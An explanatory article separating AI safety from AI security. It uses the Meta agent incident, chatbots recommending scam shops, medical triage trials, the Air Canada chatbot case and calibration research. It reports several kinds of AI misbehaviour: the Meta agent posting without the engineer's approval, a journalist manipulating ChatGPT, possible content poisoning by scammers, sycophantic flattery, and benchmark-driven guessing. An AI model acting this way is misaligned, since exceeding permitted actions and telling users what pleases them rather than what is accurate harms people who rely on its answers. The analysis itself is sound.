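# Safety versus security in deployed AI systems: how a system nobody has attacked can still do harm

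## What is the difference between a safe AI system and a secure one?

A safe AI system does not cause unintended harm in normal or foreseeable use, while a secure one withstands deliberate attack on its data, its model or its operation. A system can be one without being the other. Most of the systems covered here run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces answers, summaries or instructions in words. Some are agents, which can also act through tools, for instance by running commands or changing records. An LLM or an agent can resist every attacker and still hurt the people who use it, often because it gives a wrong answer and someone acts on it.

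That happened at Meta in March 2026. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was supposed to give its analysis only to that engineer, but it posted a reply on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported from internal messages and an incident report. A second employee followed the reply, which was wrong, and as a result staff without authorisation could see sensitive company and user data. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity grade.

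No attacker took part. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only posted an answer, with a footer marking it as a bot. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the advice would have avoided the incident if they had known better or done other checks.

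This is true, and human colleagues post bad advice on forums too. But if only one engineer's habit of double-checking prevents a wrong answer from exposing data, the process has a weakness that better defences against intruders will not fix. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had not needed privileged access to cause the breach, only "a human to trust its output."

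### Two definitions and a noisy telephone line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines AI safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, even when the inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot make unauthorized changes) and availability (they cannot take the system down).

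A security problem, on this account, needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is something of value, such as the model, its training data or the job it performs. The adversary is a person or group who means to cause harm or gain something without permission, and the vulnerability is a weakness they can exploit. The Meta incident involved an asset (the exposed data) and arguably a vulnerability (an agent that posted without asking), but no adversary. Meta still had good reason to treat it as a security incident, because the effect was a loss of confidentiality, as in a break-in, but the cause was a safety failure. Lin and colleagues classify problems by cause, which determines what would have prevented the harm.

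They illustrate the difference with an old problem from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a line whose noise sometimes garbles a character. To catch these errors, she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and compares the result with S. If noise has changed the message, the two will almost certainly differ. But if Eve intercepts the message and deliberately rewrites it, she can use the public formula to compute a new checksum that matches her version, and Bob will not detect the change. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a keyed code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot produce without the secret key *k* that only Alice and Bob hold.

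The analogy explains well why protection against accidents fails against an intelligent opponent, but it can obscure the fact that strong security does not bring safety with it, because a keyed code would also catch most line noise. Suppose Alice writes down the wrong train time. Neither code catches the mistake, because neither compares the message with the timetable. Her message reaches Bob intact and authentic, and he misses his train. An LLM's wrong answer is usually of this kind. The right system sent it to the right user over an encrypted connection, and nobody tampered with it.

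Bob also played a part in missing his train, and there are terms for the human errors in such failures. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, as the second employee at Meta did. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting an output that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own evidence or judgement. Many organisations try to contain these errors with an escalation path, a set route for passing doubtful or high-stakes cases from the AI system to a named person with authority to decide. At Meta, such a path could have sent any advice affecting access to user data to the owner of the affected system before anyone tried it.

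### Four combinations

Safety and security are independent, so a deployed system can have both, only one, or neither. Lin and colleagues give two examples of systems with only one. An autonomous vehicle may drive safely in normal conditions even though a hacker could reach its controls remotely, and a medical AI may protect its records from intruders while biases in its model harm patients.

Meta's agent is also secure but unsafe, if we accept Clayton's description of a "secure development environment". ChatGPT's web search has problems with both safety and security. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes how a BBC journalist manipulated ChatGPT from outside, tricking it into telling other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. ChatGPT has also sent shoppers to bad websites in answer to ordinary questions.

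Systems that are both safe and secure are mostly mundane. The US Postal Service's machines for reading handwritten addresses are a plausible example. They pass envelopes they cannot read to a human, a typical error only delays a letter, and an outsider gains little by fooling them.

| | Secure | Not secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A postal address reader that hands illegible envelopes to a person | A driverless car that copes well with ordinary traffic but whose controls a remote attacker could take over |
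| **Not safe** | Meta's internal agent, which no outsider breached and whose wrong advice exposed data | ChatGPT's web search, which a journalist could manipulate and which also recommends bad shops unprompted |

These placements are judgements about a system in a particular use, and they can change if the use changes. For example, the postal reader would belong in a different cell if someone used it to read prescriptions.

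### Other meanings of the same two words

Much of the field uses "safety" more broadly. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" under safety. Lin and colleagues trace this broad usage to the mid-2000s, when the people who worried about AI safety were thinking of hypothetical superhuman systems. "Safety" then meant protecting humanity from such systems, and whether the danger came from an accident or an enemy seemed secondary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, belongs to a narrower tradition. It concentrates on accidents in machine learning and treats security as a neighbouring field.

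Whether a case counts as a safety or a security problem can depend on the definition used. Suppose someone asks a working chatbot to write disinformation and it complies. Bengio and colleagues count this under safety, because they reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. Lin and colleagues count it under security, because the person means harm.

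*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, addresses the confusion between the two terms. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the two research communities had grown up somewhat separately, with different objectives and no agreed definitions. Qi and colleagues recommended following aviation and nuclear power, which often distinguish accidents from malicious acts and plan for both. They also warned that safety and security depend on each other and sometimes conflict. Safety needs security because an attacker who can switch off a content filter can remove a safety measure. But some training that hardens a model against attack can make it behave worse for ordinary users.

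Governments have added another meaning of "security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or free speech. "Security" in the new name chiefly means protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI, whereas Lin and colleagues use the word to mean the security of the AI system itself.

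Professional security bodies also address problems that involve no attacker. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software vulnerabilities, published its first top ten for LLM applications in 2023 and ranked overreliance ninth. In the 2025 edition, misinformation took ninth place, and its entry includes overreliance. Neither entry requires an attacker, and OWASP's recommended remedies include human oversight, checking answers against outside sources and training users. A practical argument for listing these problems is that many companies already have a security team that works through OWASP's lists, so a listed hazard at least gets reviewed. The danger is that the team then uses the tools it knows, which are mostly designed to stop intruders.

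The narrow definitions are more useful for deciding what to fix. Under the broad meaning of safety, a company could spend a year on filters against malicious prompts and truthfully report that it had invested in AI safety, without fixing the wrong answers its system gives to customers' tax questions. As Lin and colleagues concede, the broad meaning is useful in public debate and high-level policy, where the aim is to cover every serious risk at once.

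### A precedent from car engineering

Car makers met the same problem before LLMs existed, when they began to fit cameras and radar that could brake or steer. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, covered malfunctions such as a failed sensor, a wrong signal from a chip or a program crash. A later standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covered attacks on vehicles. Neither covered the case where a camera works exactly to specification but misses a white trailer against a bright sky. The car then fails to brake, although no part has broken and nobody has hacked it.

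ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, fills this gap. It covers hazards that arise because a function, as designed and built, is not good enough for the situation in which it is used. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver treating a lane-keeping aid as an autopilot and no longer watching the road. In discussions of AI advice this is called overreliance, and the standard requires the manufacturer to plan for it. Meta replied that the engineer should have checked, but under the car makers' rule the design has to account for a user's predictable failure to check.

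In this method, engineers first sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazards by improving the function or restricting where it operates. They use analysis, simulation and road testing to find unknown hazards, so that customers encounter as few of them as possible. The work stops when the remaining risk is acceptable.

An LLM that gives wrong tax advice fits the pattern closely. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a test in which the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 consumer questions to each of six AI tools. For one question, a researcher asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the error and gave advice that could have put a saver in breach of the tax authority's rules. Nothing malfunctioned in the sense of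 ISO 26262, and ordinary savers make mistakes like the one in the question.

ISO 21448 is a limited precedent because it applies to road vehicles. A lane-keeping system meets a much narrower range of situations than a chatbot that takes questions on anything. A car that fails to brake also tends to cause a crash that someone investigates, while a saver who overpays into an ISA on a chatbot's advice may find out a year later or never, and the company behind the chatbot may not hear of it.

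### Scam shops: a criminal, but perhaps no attack

A definition based on intent is hard to apply when someone has bad intentions but has not broken into anything. A November 2026 study by Podqi, a brand-protection company, found many such cases. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity scripted shopping questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand, whether it ships abroad and what regional websites it has. About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a website that Podqi classed as risky. Landymore reports rates of 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% gave a warning.

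CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that Perplexity, when asked about the streetwear brand Stussy, named a fake shop, us-stussy.com, as the official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". The real site is stussy.com. Answers to questions about regional websites were wrong most often, 16% of the time, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*. Some of these answers concerned brands that have no local shop, so the question's false premise encouraged a false answer. ChatGPT warned one user that copies of Birkenstock shoes were common on cut-price marketplaces, but then cited a dead domain, birkenstockonsales.com, as a source.

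The percentages have limitations. Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, and its sample included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. Clubic notes that the AI model that classified the websites changed between the two rounds of tests. Because the questions were scripted, the results do not show how often real shoppers encounter the problem, as unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) cautions. CBS News puts the share of affected answers at more than 18%, perhaps because it counts answers that drew on a bad site as well as those that displayed one.

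Whether these are failures of safety or of security depends on what the third party did. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that Podqi flagged 718 of the 4,437 domains it examined, and that 367 of these were inactive. An inactive domain is dangerous because anyone can buy the name and open a counterfeit shop there. Until someone does, there is no adversary, so a chatbot that recommends the domain has made a safety error.

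The other 351 domains were suspected fakes, and criminals usually run fake shops. If a criminal built the shop to deceive human shoppers, and the chatbot merely came across it as a search engine might, then the attack targets the shopper and leaves the chatbot's data, model and operation unchanged. This is still a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions, because the chatbot has done its ordinary job badly in foreseeable conditions. Scam shops are an ordinary hazard of the open web, and a system that recommends shops has to cope with them.

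This becomes a security problem if the criminal writes pages in order to steer the chatbot. The asset is then the chatbot's recommendations, the vulnerability is its poor judgement of sources, and the adversary is exploiting it on purpose. This may have happened in Britain. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and lost its website, ChatGPT began to show shoppers links to cloned versions. TechSpot's *PSA* cites Anna Jones of the scam-checking service Ask Silver, who suggested that scammers might have "poisoned" the model with misleading content. She also gave a simpler explanation, that people were still searching for a shop that no longer had an official website, and the clones took its place.

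The shopper sees the same link and loses the same money whether a scammer planted the link for the chatbot or the chatbot found it by accident. Intent is therefore a workable test for people who can investigate the cause, but of little use to anyone who sees only the chatbot's answer. The remedies also overlap more here than in the Meta case. A chatbot that checked every shop against the brand's own list of retailers would stop many deliberately planted links as well as those it found by accident. If nobody has shown that a scammer targeted the AI system itself, "safety" is the better word, because the failure would occur without such an attack.

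The companies' replies would fit either diagnosis. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards. According to Daily Pakistan, Google pointed to the source links that let users verify Gemini's answers. According to Clubic, Perplexity said it had never claimed 100% accuracy. Google's reply in particular, like Meta's, relies on the person who receives the answer to catch the error.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

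A wrong answer does damage only when someone acts on it and the action goes badly. In November 2024, ChatGPT's search gave a developer code that pointed to a fake website for a cryptocurrency service. He ran the code, the site captured his private key, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

The expected number of losses is the product of the steps:

losses per day = answers per day × share harmfully wrong × share of those acted on × share of those that cause a loss

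Suppose a hypothetical company's assistant gives customers 10,000 answers a day, and 2% of them, or 200, are harmfully wrong. If customers act on half of those, and one in twenty of these actions causes a loss, customers suffer five losses a day, or about 1,800 a year.

If the company had perfect security, no outsider could reach the model, alter its data or slip it a malicious instruction. But none of the 200 wrong answers came from an outsider, so all four numbers and the five losses would stay the same. The losses would fall if a smaller share of answers were wrong, if people acted on a smaller share of the wrong answers, or if a smaller share of those actions were hard to undo. Halving any one of these shares would reduce the losses to two and a half a day, and halving all three would reduce them to about six every ten days.

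Some of these improvements have drawbacks. Suppose the company adds a stern warning to every answer, and customers then act on a quarter of the bad answers instead of half. Losses fall to two and a half. But if customers had been acting on good answers at the same rate as bad ones, they now ignore another 2,450 of the 9,800 remaining answers each day, most of which were presumably useful. The warning reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Showing it only on doubtful answers would cause much less underreliance, provided the system could identify them.

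Real studies rarely measure the whole chain. Podqi's figures imply that about 5% of answers recommended a risky website (57% of 9%), but Podqi did not track whether shoppers bought anything there. Using an average rate for the missing step would be unreliable, because people ignore absurd answers and act on believable ones, and they often ask an AI system because they cannot judge the matter themselves. The errors they act on are therefore not a random sample. The sum also counts every loss as one, whatever its size, so the wrong reply on Meta's forum would count the same as a pair of counterfeit shoes.

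## How does an AI system that knows the answer still give misleading advice?

In a loose sense, an LLM knows an answer if it gives that answer whenever someone supplies all the relevant facts. But users often leave out details whose importance they can't judge, or word the question in a way that invites a particular reply. They may also miss the right suggestion when it appears alongside two wrong ones. The advice can then mislead them even though the model would pass an exam on the subject.

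### The Oxford trial

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine they were ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, including a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold, and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. Participants chose one of five steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

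The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group consulted OpenAI's GPT-4o, one consulted Meta's Llama 3, and one consulted Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

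When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with these users, the control group did no worse at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

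The models were therefore excellent at identifying conditions, but this was almost useless to the people consulting them. The models were less reliable at recommending actions, and were wrong nearly half the time even when given the whole case.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
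| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first problem was that participants left out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With gaps like these, the models named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations.

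More correct answers were lost after the model had named a right condition than before. On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. This was not simply the participants' fault, because they needed help identifying the illness and the model left them to choose between two or three possibilities.

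Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic sign of this kind of bleed, so the model had some reason to answer differently. A doctor who heard the first message would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, these symptoms can mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous.

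The trial has two main limitations. First, participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Real patients are more frightened, but they don't need to reread a description to know their symptoms. Second, the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

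### Newer models, but no real patients

Most tests of newer models use a written case instead of a patient. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, on 112 psychiatric cases. Of the 15 chatbots, 14 were released between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated the urgency too low in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). Across all cases, 97.1% of their errors were recommendations for faster care than the case required.

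The chatbots handled emergencies much better than the Oxford trial might suggest, but they had an easier task. Another LLM wrote each message, typically over 500 words long, and was instructed to include every fact needed for the decision. No symptoms were forgotten, and no patient had to understand the reply. Bean and colleagues had also tried simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. The simulated results predicted the human ones only weakly for actions and not at all for conditions. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore show that recent models seldom miss a psychiatric emergency when a message describes it fully. A trial with real users is still needed to find out what happens when the description is incomplete.

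### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it within days. The team reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) that the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the doctors who set the standard did.

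The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results and one without. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency, such as one playing down the symptoms. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases and 960 answers in all. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and choose one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

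The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, which cover only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. After comments from the journal's reviewers, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers. Across both sets, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

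In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite four doses from an inhaler, and in the version with test results, a raised carbon dioxide level suggested that the patient's breathing was beginning to fail. Several answers treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Weilnhammer and colleagues found similar reasoning in the psychiatric emergencies that chatbots missed. The chatbots often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly, but chose a lower level of urgency because a standard sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

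OpenAI replied, according to Pulse Today, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. One of the journal's reviewers had raised the same concern and suggested letting the system answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued to the reviewers that complete, well-organised cases give a chatbot the best possible conditions, so it was unlikely to do better with real patients. The Oxford trial supports them on one point, since real users do leave things out. But in a real conversation the chatbot can ask for the missing information, which the exam format did not allow.

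In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the Mount Sinai cases through six recent models to test how much the format mattered. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. On the four vignettes covering the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original exam prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

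Most of that variation comes from converting prose answers into grades. Every free answer that counted as a miss had recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, and most advised being seen that same day and going to the emergency department if some further sign appeared. The graders were two of the six models under test. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached, so they recorded "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked two of these answers considered them safe. About 60% of all the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

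Only some of the results favour ChatGPT Health's defenders. In an earlier experiment with their own cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in 0–24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, and in every trial when they could write freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage. In the later experiment, which used the original cases, free answers to patient-style messages did slightly worse overall, and the current version withdraws the general claim.

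Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, offer another explanation for the missed emergencies. They separate a model's estimate that a patient needs emergency care, *p*, from its willingness to act on that estimate. Suppose missing an emergency is *r* times as costly as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending the patient is then the better choice whenever *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

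*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily, the model should send anyone whose chance of needing that care is above about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A model that estimates the chances well but uses too high a threshold will send sick people home. Nobody at Mount Sinai had told ChatGPT Health what threshold to use.

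Yamin and colleagues, who work at Microsoft (a major investor in OpenAI) and Carnegie Mellon University, tested this on GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. GPT-5-mini was very good at ranking patients by how likely they were to need emergency care. When the researchers told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. But the threshold doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

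The 51.6% figure is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It depends mainly on one asthma case, and the doctor who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that this case required the emergency department. However, the exam format cannot be the whole explanation. With the original prompt and the test results included, the six models in the replication sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of its 16 answers on this case. The replication ran only one of the 16 variants, but ChatGPT Health also rated that variant's urgency too low. Something about the product or its underlying model made it less cautious than its competitors on this case.

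The replication also does not affect the findings on suicide safeguards. ChatGPT Health could show a banner directing the user to a crisis line. In one scenario, the patient described suicidal thoughts and a method. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the team added laboratory results and vital signs. In two other scenarios with a method, it never appeared. The safeguard was therefore unreliable, whatever one thinks of multiple-choice triage.

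### When the question suggests the answer

Participants in the Oxford trial sometimes asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 deliberately tested loaded questions. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put ten questions in each of five fields (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026).

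Those figures are high partly because of the questions. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers chose fields that attract misinformation and worded the prompts to push the chatbots towards false claims or harmful advice. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. If one health question in 20 were of this kind, a 50% failure rate on such questions would add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate for health questions. The chatbots tested were also the versions available in February 2025.

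The audit is still relevant to ordinary use, because people ask loaded questions sincerely. Someone who has read that clinics cure arthritis with stem cells will ask which clinic is best without meaning to trick the chatbot. The saver in the Which? test who asked how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance made the same kind of mistake, and ChatGPT answered as if that figure were correct.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. Training is one likely cause, because developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that confirm what they already believe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said afterwards that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened other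 parts of the training that kept flattery in check.

The ChatGPT Health test recently measured how far a user's framing can move advice, using remarks such as one that the patient's family thinks it is nothing. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of answers without such a remark and in 13.3% with one. The effect on patients was limited, since only about three of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level the doctors accepted. In urgent cases with a single right answer, the remark had no statistically significant effect. ChatGPT Health's advice therefore shifted mostly where the evidence allowed two answers. A sensible adviser's advice might shift there too, but the adviser would also ask why the family thinks it is nothing.

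A model's advice can also change with the user's tone, even when the user has expressed no opinion. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions in more emotional or colloquial language and compared the models' advice with doctors' judgements of the original versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical content, so the researchers separately analysed the cases where most doctors gave the same advice before and after rewriting. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, averaged over changes of both tone and gender, while the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. This differs from sycophancy but has the same practical effect, because two patients with the same illness can get different advice depending on how they write.

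### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also have the right answer on its website while its chatbot gives customers the wrong one. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto for about C$1,640 and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow claims after travel.

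Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

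Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct policy. Rivers answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

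The link had served as a kind of disclaimer, since Moffatt could use it to check the answer. Many companies now rely on something similar, a line under the chat window warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Rivers's reasoning suggests that such a line is a weak defence, because customers can't tell from it which answers to doubt, and they have good reason to trust an answer about fares on an airline's own site. That reasoning would apply to an LLM as easily as to Air Canada's chatbot, which was probably something simpler, given the date.

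The decision does not bind other courts, and Rivers did not have to rule on an explicit warning. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part, so he did not decide whether well-drafted terms could have protected it. Because the claim depended on reasonable reliance, a specific notice beside the answer, such as "this assistant cannot confirm refund rules", might have changed the result. But customers who saw it would reasonably wonder why the assistant answers refund questions at all.

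## Why do AI answers and summaries sound more certain than they should?

A confidence figure beside each answer would help customers more than a general warning does, if the assistant were calibrated, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration using the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

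### Measuring the gap

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To get one figure for all its answers, researchers usually sort them into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

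If the same assistant also gives 60 answers at 70% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 at 50% confidence, of which 20 (50%) are right, the three gaps are 20, 5 and 0 points. The ECE is (100 × 20 + 60 × 5 + 40 × 0) ÷ 200, or 11.5 points. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so underconfidence in one bin can't cancel overconfidence in another.

An LLM's "confidence" can mean three things, so it matters which one we measure. The first is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities it computes for each possible next piece of text. The second is the confidence it can state if a user asks, such as "I'm 90% sure", which may not match that internal probability. The third is the confidence its tone conveys, since readers may take a fluent, unhedged sentence as a sign of confidence even when it contains no figure.

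Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model assigned a low probability to any one date. But each reply gave the date without qualification, so someone who asked only once would have had no way of telling that it was a guess.

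### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations and trace them to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Alan Turing devised a method that gives a good estimate of how much a sample has missed, based on the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

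The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Post-training, in which developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant, should teach it to do this. But developers compare their models on benchmarks that mostly award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers its expected score.

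Now suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering is better than abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which, after multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*), becomes

*p* − *t* > 0, or *p* > *t*

With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point and the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

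The marking scheme can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets ten of them right. Under the usual marking, the guesser wins 70 to 60 despite its 30 wrong answers. If the scheme deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guesser loses 40 to 60.

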